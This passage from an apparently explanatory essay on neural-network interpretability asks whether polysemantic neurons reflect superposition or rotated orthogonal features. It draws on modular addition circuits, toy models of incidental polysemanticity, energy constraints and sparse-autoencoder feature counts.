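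The network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/113, and the network represents it by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa). Using the standard trigonometric identities, such as

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb),

the neurons combine the angles of a and b into the cosine and sine of ω(a + b). For each possible answer c, the output layer then computes cos(ω(a + b − c)) and adds up the results over the frequencies. The total is highest when c is the correct sum.

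The trained network used five frequencies, so it needed ten features, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that the matrix from the neurons to the outputs could be closely approximated using only ten directions. The predicted cosines and sines explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the activations' projections onto these directions. Keeping only the part of the activations that lies along the ten directions halved the loss, while removing that part raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing. This is good evidence that the network uses these ten features and little else in a layer with room for 512.

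The features still share neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula involving the cosines and sines of a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. Most neurons are thus tied to one frequency, so the ReLU axes matter. Within a frequency, though, the cosine and sine features share a group of neurons. The group for frequency 14 has 44 neurons, although two would be enough to give each feature its own.

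Are the cosine and sine directions perpendicular? We can work this out for a simpler network, without attention, that He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They used a modulus of 23 and 512 ReLU neurons. After training, each neuron had a single frequency and a phase φ, which is its starting angle on the circle. Up to a constant, its input was

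cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ) = 2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ).

It is easiest to see what happens next if the neuron squares this input instead of applying a ReLU. The substitution is reasonable because He and colleagues swapped the activation function after training and found that accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with x² or |x|. With x or x³ it fell to about 4 per cent, which is chance level for 23 possible answers. What matters is the part of the ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as a square does. The squared input is

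2 cos²(ω(a − b)/2) × [1 + cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ)],

and the last term separates into the two features:

cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ) = cos(2φ) cos(ω(a + b)) − sin(2φ) sin(ω(a + b)).

So a neuron with phase φ weights the cosine feature by cos(2φ) and the sine feature by −sin(2φ). It responds to both unless 2φ is a multiple of 90 degrees. The features can be negative, but the 1 inside the brackets keeps the activation from going negative. The factor in front depends on a − b and scales both features by the same amount.

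Across all the neurons with one frequency, the inner product of the two directions is −½ times the sum of sin(4φ). He and colleagues found that these neurons' phases were spread almost evenly around the circle, and that the average of sin(4φ) was close to zero. The neurons also had nearly equal weights, so the two directions are close to perpendicular. For example, with three neurons whose values of 2φ are 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the cosine direction is (1, −0.5, −0.5) and the sine direction is (0, −0.87, 0.87). The second and third neurons respond to both features, but the inner product is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0.

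Training puts little pressure on neurons to line up with the cosine or the sine, because a network with many neurons gains little from it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) includes a proof that ReLU neurons with random phases can perform modular addition, with a probability of success that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern of single frequencies and evenly spread phases in a generalised version of the task. The pattern is not universal, however. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that different training settings led networks to learn different circuits.

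### Was x + y the feature all along?

Chan raises the objection that the neurons in his example only look polysemantic because we have chosen the wrong features. If the features are instead the sum u = x + y and the difference v = x − y, the first neuron responds only to u and the third only to v, so neither is polysemantic. There is still no superposition, because u, v and their absolute values also have four perpendicular readouts.

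Both pairs can be read from the activations equally well, so the activations don't determine which description is right. Independence doesn't determine it either, because if x and y are independent normal variables with the same variance, so are their sum and difference. The answer would be clearer if x and y were usually zero. An input with only x active would then activate both u and v, which would make x and y the simpler description of the data.

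In the idealised version, the network's output uses only h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, the absolute values of u and v, and never uses x or y separately. I therefore think the objection has the stronger case for this network. But a network that also had to output x would use the readout for x, and its neurons would serve both purposes.

Modular addition is harder to redescribe in this way. Measuring the angles from a different starting point would replace the cosine and sine with another perpendicular pair, but only a few neurons would line up with the new pair, because the neurons' phases are spread around the whole circle. The mixing disappears only if we count the angle as a single two-dimensional feature. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) uses "monosemantic" in roughly this sense, for a neuron with a single frequency, and shows that training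 a single neuron on the task does not always produce a single-frequency neuron.

We could instead count each possible sum as a feature, such as "the sum is 17". The transformer with a modulus of 113 then has 113 features, all represented within the same ten directions, so their directions have to overlap. The output layer can still pick out the right one. By the geometric definition, these features are in superposition, even though they are far fewer than the 512 neurons.

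Modular addition is therefore an example of polysemanticity without superposition only if the cosine and the sine count as two features. Even then, they are coordinates of the same angle, so they are much more closely related than poetry and dice. Chan thinks that computations like this explain some apparently polysemantic neurons, but not the clearest cases in language models.

### Correlated features that share a direction

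Features that tend to occur together can share a single direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* tested this with a network that had to store three pairs of features in two dimensions. The features in each pair were always active together, but their values were otherwise unrelated. When the pairs were rarely active, the network stored all six features in a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the pairs became more common, their members gradually merged. For a pair with values a and b, the network kept (a + b)/√2 and discarded (a − b)/√2. When the pairs were very common, the result matched that of principal component analysis, which keeps the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most.

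A neuron that lies along a merged direction responds to both a and b. No decoder can fully separate them, so this is not superposition. For example, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 produce the same activation as a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. If the pair is always active, the best estimate of a is half the sum, which accounts for only half of a's variance. By contrast, the network can still recover individual words from the closely spaced directions that Prieto and colleagues found for words such as "December" and "Christmas". These closely spaced directions were more common when training included weight decay, which penalises large weights.

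Chan suggests that merging might explain some neurons that seem to combine unrelated things. For example, image collections contain traces of cameras and editing software that people rarely notice, and these traces could link subjects that have nothing else in common. To check this, a researcher would have to look for the correlation in the training data. Chan doubts that merging explains the most obvious cases, where the features are almost certainly unrelated.

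When the toy models had enough dimensions, they stored correlated features in perpendicular directions. With fewer dimensions, they placed the features close together, and they merged them only when there was no longer room for both. Merging can thus produce polysemantic neurons without superposition, but in these experiments it had the same cause as superposition, a shortage of dimensions.

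## Why does training mix features when there are enough neurons?

In the toy models just described, features merged because the network had run out of dimensions. But a neuron can also end up with two unrelated features when the layer has more than enough neurons for all its features. Chan considered this incidental polysemanticity one of the most likely alternatives to superposition. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues show how it can happen by chance in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024).

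### A toy model with spare neurons

*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report on the same work, describes the network in detail. The network is a small autoencoder with n features and m hidden neurons, where m is at least n. As in *Toy Models of Superposition*, it computes h = Wf and reconstructs the features as ReLU(Wᵀh), but it has no offsets. The hidden neurons have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative. Each training input contains exactly one active feature, with a value of 1.

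Training minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute activations. The loss is the sum, over all features i, of

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + [the sum over all other features j of ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩)²] + λ‖wᵢ‖₁.

The first term favours feature directions of length 1. The second, the interference, adds to the loss only when two directions form an angle of less than 90 degrees. Neither term changes if we rotate all the directions together, so without the penalty the neuron axes would have no special status. The penalty favours directions along the neuron axes because, for a given length, ‖wᵢ‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, is smallest when only one weight is nonzero.

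Giving each feature its own neuron reduces the first two terms to zero. But two features can also share a neuron with weights of +1 and −1, as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension. Only one feature is active at a time here, so the reconstruction is still perfect. The penalty is the same as with separate neurons, so the loss is too.

### How one neuron wins each feature

At the start of training, every feature has small random weights on all m neurons. Ignoring interference and a constant factor, the size of each weight then changes at the rate

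(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) × |weight| − λ.

The first part is proportional to the weight, while the second is the same for every weight. Weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. For example, if λ = 0.01 and ‖wᵢ‖² = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1. A weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.02, and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. As ‖wᵢ‖ approaches 1, the threshold rises and more weights shrink to zero, until a single neuron represents the feature. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/λ.

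Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. The noise can favour the neuron axes only if its distribution along them differs from its distribution along other directions. Independent Gaussian noise of equal strength in every neuron would not favour them, because its distribution is the same in every direction.

The neuron with the largest initial weight for a feature is the most likely to end up representing it. By chance, the same neuron may have the largest initial weight for both dogs and aeroplanes. If its two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and one or both of the weights shrink to zero. If the weights have opposite signs, the ReLU in the output removes the interference, and the neuron can keep representing both features.

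### How many collisions to expect

By symmetry, a given pair of features has a 1/m chance of starting with its largest weights on the same neuron, and half of these pairs have opposite signs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of lasting collisions is

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n(n − 1)/(4m), or roughly n²/(4m).

As in the birthday problem, there are far more pairs than individual features, so collisions are common even when there are many neurons to choose from. For 256 features, the formula gives:

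| Neurons | Expected neurons with two features | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 16,384 | 1 | 0.006% |

The experiments in *Incidental polysemanticity* used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/m, as predicted, and the factor of one quarter was fairly accurate. The formula is an approximation because interference from other features can change which neuron ends up representing a feature.

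Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient way to reduce collisions. With a million features, a network would need about 250 billion neurons to bring the expected number of collisions down to one.

### Why collisions persist

Suppose two features share a neuron and a second neuron is idle. Moving one of the features to the idle neuron would leave the final loss unchanged but raise the loss along the way. If the feature's direction turns gradually from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), its length stays at 1 and the reconstruction stays perfect, but the sum of its absolute weights rises from 1 to 1.41 halfway through, then falls back to 1. Nothing pushes gradient descent over this barrier, since the solution on the other side is no better.

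*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests splitting a shared neuron in two, but does not test the idea. A researcher would copy the neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and continue training in the hope that each copy ends up representing one feature.

A commenter on the report predicted that collisions would become much rarer if features sometimes occurred together, because two features on a shared neuron would then sometimes cancel. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. Chan makes a similar argument about sparse features in general. If two independent features are each present in 1 per cent of inputs, they occur together in only one input in 10,000, so the pressure in training to separate them is weak, and regularisation or random variation in the gradients could easily outweigh it.

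The toy model also differs from ordinary networks in using an L1 penalty on activations, which is uncommon. Activation functions are a more usual source of preferred axes. The shared neuron's activation rises for one feature and falls for the other, which a ReLU neuron cannot do from a baseline of zero, so the model is a poor match for a neuron that fires strongly for both poetry and dice. The report suggests that such a neuron might cause no errors if the two features occur in different contexts and later layers use the context to tell them apart.

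### Networks with the same loss but different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found that training settings can determine how polysemantic a network becomes, even when the settings barely affect its performance. They generated 512 features, each active in one input out of 64 on average, and used a fixed random projection to compress them into 64 numbers. The network had to recover the original features from these numbers using a hidden layer of ReLU neurons. In the main comparison, this layer had 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features.

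They activated one feature at a time and measured each neuron's response. A neuron's score was its strongest response divided by the sum of its responses to all the features, and they counted it as monosemantic if the score was above 0.999.

Networks trained with low learning rates had many polysemantic neurons, most of which responded to most of the features. Those trained with higher learning rates had far more monosemantic neurons. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 features each had one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four features had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. Yet all the networks reached almost exactly the same loss.

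The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had small positive biases. A bias is the learned offset added to a neuron's input before the ReLU. As in the earlier toy models, a negative bias lets the ReLU remove interference from other features.

Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training. They started the biases at around −1, while the typical input to a neuron was about 0.125. No neuron could activate at first, so they used weight decay to shrink the biases until some did. They turned weight decay off for the second half of training. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, and the loss was, if anything, slightly lower.

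This suggests that the loss has several separate minima that are nearly equally good, and that the starting point and learning rate determine which one the network reaches. Jermyn and colleagues held this view only weakly. Their evidence was that the number of monosemantic neurons changed little after the loss levelled off.

The result does not extend to every task. When the network had to compute the absolute values of the features, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss. Starting with negative biases worked only with either a high learning rate or less weight decay. Even the most monosemantic networks for the original task kept about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, as many as there were inputs. These neurons mainly helped adjust the confidence of the network's outputs. The input represented 512 features in 64 dimensions, so some of the mixing in the hidden layer may come from having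 to undo this superposition.

Chan ran experiments without this complication and describes them, without giving figures, in a footnote to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*. He trained networks with one hidden layer to compute either the absolute value of each number in a sparse list or the AND of each pair of true-or-false inputs. In both cases, the best solution for the available number of neurons has zero loss and keeps the features separate. But training often settled on solutions with a low but nonzero loss, even with large batches and different optimisers. When he made the networks much wider, they consistently reached zero loss, but their neurons were still polysemantic.

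The absolute-value task shows how a network can have perfect outputs and mixed neurons. The solution with separate features uses |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But a wider network can also use

|x| = 2 ReLU(x) − x

and calculate the final x from the four mixed neurons in the multiplication example, which respond to x + y, −x − y, x − y and y − x. This also gives the exact answer, so the reconstruction error gives training no reason to prefer the first solution. This is one possible mixed solution, not necessarily one that Chan's networks learned.

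### When separate neurons cost less

An additional constraint could make one of the equally good solutions better than the others. In the brain, neurons use energy to fire and cannot fire at a negative rate. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that, under certain conditions, these two constraints favour one feature per neuron. The closest equivalents in machine learning are penalties on large activations or weights, and ReLUs.

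A neuron's energy use can be measured by its average squared activation, which equals its variance plus the square of its average activation. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. A neuron that represents only f₁ needs a baseline of 1 to avoid negative activations. A neuron that computes 0.8f₁ − 0.6f₂ has the same variance but can fall as low as −1.4, so it needs a baseline of 1.4. Both features average zero, so each neuron's average activation equals its baseline. The energy is therefore 0.33 + 1² = 1.33 for the first neuron and 0.33 + 1.4² = 2.29 for the second.

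The general proof assumes that the features are independent and that the activations are a linear function of them, as in this example. A correction to the paper shows why linearity matters by describing a nonlinear, mixed representation that predicts the data perfectly with half the energy of the best linear one.

In experiments with simple linear networks, features separated only when Whittington and colleagues combined nonnegativity with penalties on activations and weights. Encouraging sparse activations was not enough. This is consistent with Lecomte and colleagues' model, where the L1 penalty ensures that each feature uses few neurons but doesn't stop two features from using the same one.

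### Which combinations of values occur

Features don't have to be independent for training to give them separate neurons. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) argue that separation depends mostly on whether the features can take extreme values at the same time. If two features never reach their minimum together, a neuron that adds them needs a smaller baseline, so mixing can save energy.

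The 45-degree rotation from the previous section provides a worked case. Compare two ways of representing f₁ and f₂ with two nonnegative neurons. In the first, each neuron represents one feature. In the second, the neurons represent (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Both have the smallest baseline that prevents negative activations, and all the combinations listed are equally common:

| Combinations of f₁ and f₂ that occur | Baseline, separate | Energy, separate | Baseline, mixed | Energy, mixed |
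|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 1 | 4 | 1.41 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1 | 3 | 0.71 | 2 |

Baselines are per neuron, and energies are totals for both neurons. The features are uncorrelated in both rows. In the first row, both features can be −1 at the same time, and separate neurons use less energy. In the second, one feature is always zero when the other is not, and the rotated representation uses less energy. Training on the second kind of data with a penalty on activity would therefore favour polysemantic neurons, even though the feature directions are perpendicular and there is a neuron for each feature.

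For the general condition, measure each feature from its average and choose its sign so that its minimum is no farther from zero than its maximum. With two features, the best representation keeps them separate if, for every pair of nonzero weights a and b,

(min(af₁ + bf₂))² + 2ab × (the average of f₁f₂) > (a × min f₁)² + (b × min f₂)².

The minimum on the left is taken only over combinations that occur. With a = b = 1, the left side is 4 in the first row of the table and 1 in the second, while the right side is 2 in both.

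A plot of every combination of feature values that occurs can also show whether the condition holds. For uncorrelated features with a minimum of −1, the best representation separates the features if the smallest convex shape containing all the points encloses a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The square in the first row encloses this circle, but the diamond in the second does not. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which removing a single point switched the best representation from separate to mixed.

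The theory assumes a linear representation and perfect reconstruction, but similar patterns appeared in nonlinear networks. One network saw an image with a single bright pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. The network used ReLUs and was trained with penalties on activations and weights. Its neurons separated the two features when the features were independent. Removing corner combinations, in which both features take extreme values, from the training data made the neurons increasingly mixed, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlating the features while keeping all the corners had less effect than removing corners.

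The theory may also explain an apparent conflict between two studies of grid cells, neurons in the brain that track an animal's location. In one study, rewards appeared only in certain places, and the cells responded to both location and reward. In the other, rewards could appear anywhere but were more common in some places, and the cells still represented only location. When Dorrell and colleagues trained networks on a similar task, the features stayed separate unless rewards were in fixed places in every room.

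They also show how a neuron can look mixed when it isn't. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron represented only one object. A researcher who knew about only two of the objects would have found that neurons tracking the third seemed to respond to both.

### How the theory applies to sparse features

At first sight, this theory should rule out incidental polysemanticity in a ReLU layer with a penalty on activity. If two unrelated features are each either 0 or 1, all four combinations occur, and the best representation should keep them separate. But the advantage can be very small. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability p. Two separate neurons use a total energy of 2p. A single neuron that adds the features uses

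2p(1 − p) × 1² + p² × 2² = 2p + 2p².

At p = 0.01, that is only 1 per cent more. The extra energy comes entirely from inputs that contain both features, which are rare. These inputs also matter for accuracy, but when Dorrell and colleagues allowed some reconstruction error, the best representation ignored very rare combinations. So even if separate neurons are best, training may do little to separate features that start out mixed. Chan's explanation is compatible with the theory of optimal representations, which doesn't cover whether training will find the best solution.

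### Does gradient descent favour tangled representations?

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) suggests more broadly that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network represents one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. In an image generator, for example, the neurons that control hair colour might also affect the leaves in the background.

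Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each image is the output of a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Running the network on every pixel shows everything it can do, and also turns each hidden neuron's activations into a picture. They converted an evolved network that draws a skull into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation, then compared it with a network trained by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The outputs matched, but the evolved network's hidden neurons were organised around recognisable parts and symmetries, while the trained network's were disorganised.

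*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast in networks that draw a butterfly. The trained network's activation patterns are asymmetric and don't follow the butterfly's structure. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), changing a single weight in an evolved network tends to change the image in a meaningful way, while in a trained network it produces incoherent results.

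The skull comparison shows that the task does not require the disorganisation, since an ordinary layered network can produce the same image without it. It is weaker evidence about gradient descent in general, because each network learns only one image and the evolved networks grew gradually while people selected them for how their images looked. Kumar and colleagues say that other ways of using gradient descent might avoid the problem, and that evolution towards a fixed objective might not avoid it.

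*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) challenges the claim more directly. It reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to this kind of task, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. The architecture would then be at least partly responsible for the mixing. This result also fits the finding by Jermyn and colleagues that changing the training settings can greatly reduce polysemanticity without increasing the loss.

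### Is incidental polysemanticity a form of superposition?

Whether the collisions in Lecomte and colleagues' model count as superposition depends on the definition. Two colliding features have exactly opposite directions, and a decoder with a ReLU recovers both from the training inputs, so the pair meets both conditions of the geometric definition. But the layer is not in superposition under the definition that compares the number of features with the number of neurons, because it has at least as many neurons as features.

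For the colliding pair, the algebraic test in *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the same result as the geometric definition, because WᵀW has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and therefore no inverse. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) assigns each feature a capacity between 0 and 1, with a total no greater than the number of dimensions. Two features on a single axis share a capacity of at most 1, even if the neighboring neurons are idle.

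With 256 features and 256 neurons, we expect about 64 neurons to hold two features each and about 64 to hold none. Only the roughly 128 features that share a neuron meet both conditions of the geometric definition, because the others are perpendicular to every other feature. The packing degree is therefore about 128/256 = 0.5. Shi and colleagues point out that showing a layer represents more features than its width m requires evidence that more than m features can be recovered, which neuron labels cannot provide.

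If superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, incidental collisions are polysemanticity without superposition. But they don't fit Chan's description of perpendicular features that lie off the neuron axes, even though he discusses incidental polysemanticity under that heading. The colliding features point in opposite directions along a neuron axis, so they are not perpendicular. No rotation can separate them, because they would still be opposite afterward.

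The mixed neurons in the other experiments are harder to classify because Jermyn and colleagues' score measures how selectively a neuron responds, not the angles between feature directions. The earlier argument that features sharing ReLU neurons must overlap doesn't apply here, because it assumes a baseline of zero and the polysemantic neurons in their networks had positive biases. The features could therefore in principle be perpendicular.

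## What evidence would separate rotated features from superposition?

A single neuron can respond to the same things whether its layer uses superposition or rotated orthogonal features, so researchers have to study the whole layer. They can count its features, look for better axes, activate several features together, or compare the responses of many neurons.

Some of this evidence would show only that feature directions overlap, while some would show that there are more features than dimensions. Overlap alone rules out perpendicular features, but it doesn't establish superposition in the sense of more features than dimensions, because features can collide incidentally even when there are more neurons than features.

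### Counting the features in a layer

If researchers recover more than m distinct features from a layer of width m, all to the same tolerance, some of the feature directions must overlap. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes polysemanticity as a local property, which researchers can demonstrate in a single neuron, and superposition as a global property, which they can show conclusively only by finding more features than neurons.

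Counting every property that a probe recovers can overstate the number of features. Suppose a layer holds only two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, each either 0 or 1. A linear probe can recover f₁, f₂, f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, and a probe with a ReLU can recover "both are present" as ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1). That makes five recoverable properties in two dimensions without any superposition. A fair count should include only features that add their own direction to the activations, not properties a probe can calculate from features already counted.

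Linear probes can also make the count too low. Suppose d uncorrelated features have the same variance. Shi and colleagues give a proof that any linear readout from m dimensions leaves a total squared error of at least d − m times that variance. In terms of R², this means

R₁² + R₂² + … + R_d² ≤ m.

In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, each feature had an R² of one half, so the sum was 1. If every feature must have an R² of at least 0.95, linear probes can recover at most m/0.95 uncorrelated features, or about 5 per cent more than the width. To find many more, researchers need correlated features or a nonlinear decoder. But a more powerful decoder is more likely to compute properties that the layer doesn't represent.

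### Reading "social security" from three neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes that could each use only a few neurons. They trained one set of these probes to detect 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different on their own.

Many single neurons could distinguish a compound word almost perfectly from phrases that shared only one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

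Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security". Each also responded to other inputs, some more strongly, but these mostly differed from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations therefore separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. It fits the theory well, but it comes nowhere near showing that a layer has more features than neurons. They tested 21 compound words, while each MLP layer in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model has 8,192 neurons. They argue that the remaining features exist because language models handle so many phrases and facts. GPT-3, for example, can probably recall facts about more people than it has neurons, of which there are five million. But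 this argument concerns the whole network and doesn't count the features recovered from any one layer. A model might also represent a person with a combination of features that it uses for many other people.

The earlier argument about ReLU neurons makes it less likely that the compound words are perpendicular features lying off the neuron axes, although a feature spread over three neurons would fit that description. Pythia's neurons use GELU, which barely goes below zero, and only one two-word phrase can end at a given token. If these neurons are close to zero when none of their phrases is present, then phrases that strongly activate the same neuron almost certainly have overlapping directions. This would be evidence against rotated features, but it would not show that the features outnumber the neurons.

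A probe that needs several neurons may also be detecting a combination of simpler features. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's sport, for their gender and for whether they are alive. A probe for living female footballers would need all three neurons, even if each neuron represented only one feature.

They also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. Based on an idealised model of how neurons could detect many phrases, they expected superposition to produce large input weights and negative biases. They found this combination mainly in early layers and concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers probably use much more superposition than the rest. But in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, the monosemantic neurons were the ones with negative biases, so negative biases are not specific to superposition.

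### Effective features per neuron

Instead of testing named features, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate a total from a sparse autoencoder. They add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives the latent's share, pᵢ. The number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is about 2.6. Rare and weak latents add less to F. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the layer's width and treat a ratio above 1 as superposition.

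In tests on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the models' weights.

The measure also gave low values where the theory predicts little superposition. Bereska and colleagues found about 12 effective features in small transformers that reversed sequences and about 10 in those that sorted them. When they compressed the models to fewer dimensions than effective features, performance collapsed and the ratio of effective features to dimensions did not rise above 1, probably because the features in these tasks are active too often to share dimensions.

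Dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off, may make neurons more polysemantic while reducing superposition. Marshall and Kirchner found that it increases polysemanticity, because a feature spread over several neurons is less likely to be lost. Bereska and colleagues found that it reduced the number of effective features by up to half. They suggest that the extra copies of features take up space that could have held others.

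The ratio was far above 1 for a trained language model. In one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active at least some of the time. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, but a figure caption gives 10,000, or 20 per neuron. The caption's figures imply about 500 neurons, which matches the width of the layer's output to the residual stream. The layer has about four times as many hidden neurons, so the ratio would be much lower for those.

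F depends only on how activation is divided among the latents. It is calculated without testing whether each latent is a feature of the network, so these figures are not counts of recovered features. When the sparsity penalty was weak, F kept growing as Bereska and colleagues enlarged the autoencoder. It levelled off with a stronger penalty, but they still recommend using F to compare networks measured in the same way, not as an absolute number.

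### Why a large dictionary doesn't mean many features

The set of directions that a sparse autoencoder learns is called its dictionary. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They called a latent dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The last column follows from the other two:

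| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Latents still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

All three rows describe the same layer of the same model, so the last column cannot be the number of features in the layer. Larger dictionaries may pick up rarer features, but they may also split one feature across several latents. The project assumed superposition and was not designed to test it.

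A sparsity penalty can even create extra latents for perpendicular features. Suppose a two-neuron layer holds two perpendicular features, each either 0 or 1, which often occur together. Two latents are enough to reconstruct the activations. When both features are present, each latent has an activation of 1, and the penalty is proportional to their sum, 2. A third latent, along the diagonal between the two directions, could reconstruct the same activations alone with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower with three latents: one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both.

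An autoencoder with a ReLU can learn this solution exactly. If the three cases are equally common, F is 2.96 and the ratio is about 1.5, even though the layer has only two features and no superposition. Bereska and colleagues used the same weights for encoding and decoding, which rules out this exact solution, but many autoencoders don't have that restriction.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that explanations predicted the activations of latents better than those of the comparison directions. This held even when the scores used only randomly selected text, and the advantage was clearest in early layers. That is a reason to prefer latents as units of description, but it doesn't show that the layer learned them as features, because a direction can be easy to describe without being a learned feature.

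In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with randomized weights. In many settings, the latents were about as easy to explain as those from trained models, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations about as well. A random transformer has learned no features, but its activations still vary with the words in its input, which may be enough to produce latents that look meaningful. Heap and colleagues recommend using random networks as a routine comparison and measuring how abstract the latents are.

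*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) randomises the dictionary instead of the network, using directions that start at random and can hardly move during training. According to Shi and colleagues, these autoencoders score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score therefore doesn't show that training has found the network's own directions.

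Neither control shows that all latents are artefacts, since averages can hide differences between individual latents. But both undermine the argument that a layer has a million features if its dictionary has a million interpretable latents.

### Looking for better axes

If a layer's features have perpendicular directions, some rotation or reflection of the axes will give each feature its own coordinate. Researchers can therefore look for such axes and check whether every coordinate along them is interpretable.

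When features are uncorrelated and their directions are perpendicular, principal component analysis (PCA) recovers those directions as long as each feature contributes a different amount of variance. If two features contribute the same amount, the activations vary equally along every direction in the plane they span, so PCA cannot identify the feature directions within that plane.

Independent component analysis (ICA) also uses the shape of the distribution. Consider two independent features that are each nonzero in 1 per cent of inputs, with values of +1 and −1 equally likely. Each has a kurtosis of 100, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. After a 45-degree rotation, each neuron has a kurtosis of 51.5, because a mixture of independent values is closer to normal. ICA can recover the features by rotating the axes until the distributions are as far from normal as possible. It fails for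 normally distributed features. In the earlier multiplication network, for example, x and y are independent and normal, but so are their sum and difference, so ICA cannot tell which pair is the original features.

ICA usually stretches the activation space as well as rotating it, so it can separate features whose directions aren't perpendicular, provided that the features don't outnumber the dimensions. A successful result is evidence against superposition in the sense of having more features than dimensions, but researchers still have to check whether the original directions were perpendicular.

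Neither method can show that there are more features than dimensions. PCA never finds more than m components, however many features the layer holds. Bereska and colleagues ran into this limit when they considered using feature co-occurrence to identify duplicate latents. A failed search is also ambiguous, because the right axes may not exist, or they may exist for features that don't meet the method's assumptions.

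Distributed alignment search tests whether a network uses a hypothesized variable. A researcher trains a rotation to place the variable in a few chosen coordinates, swaps those coordinates between two inputs, and checks whether the network's output changes as the hypothesis predicts. If it does, this is stronger evidence than being able to read the variable from those coordinates, because it shows that they affect the output.

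But finding a rotation that separates a few variables is weak evidence about the rest of the layer. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.01 in size. A rotation can therefore separate ten randomly placed features almost perfectly, even if the layer holds a million. To rule out superposition, one rotation has to separate all the features at once.

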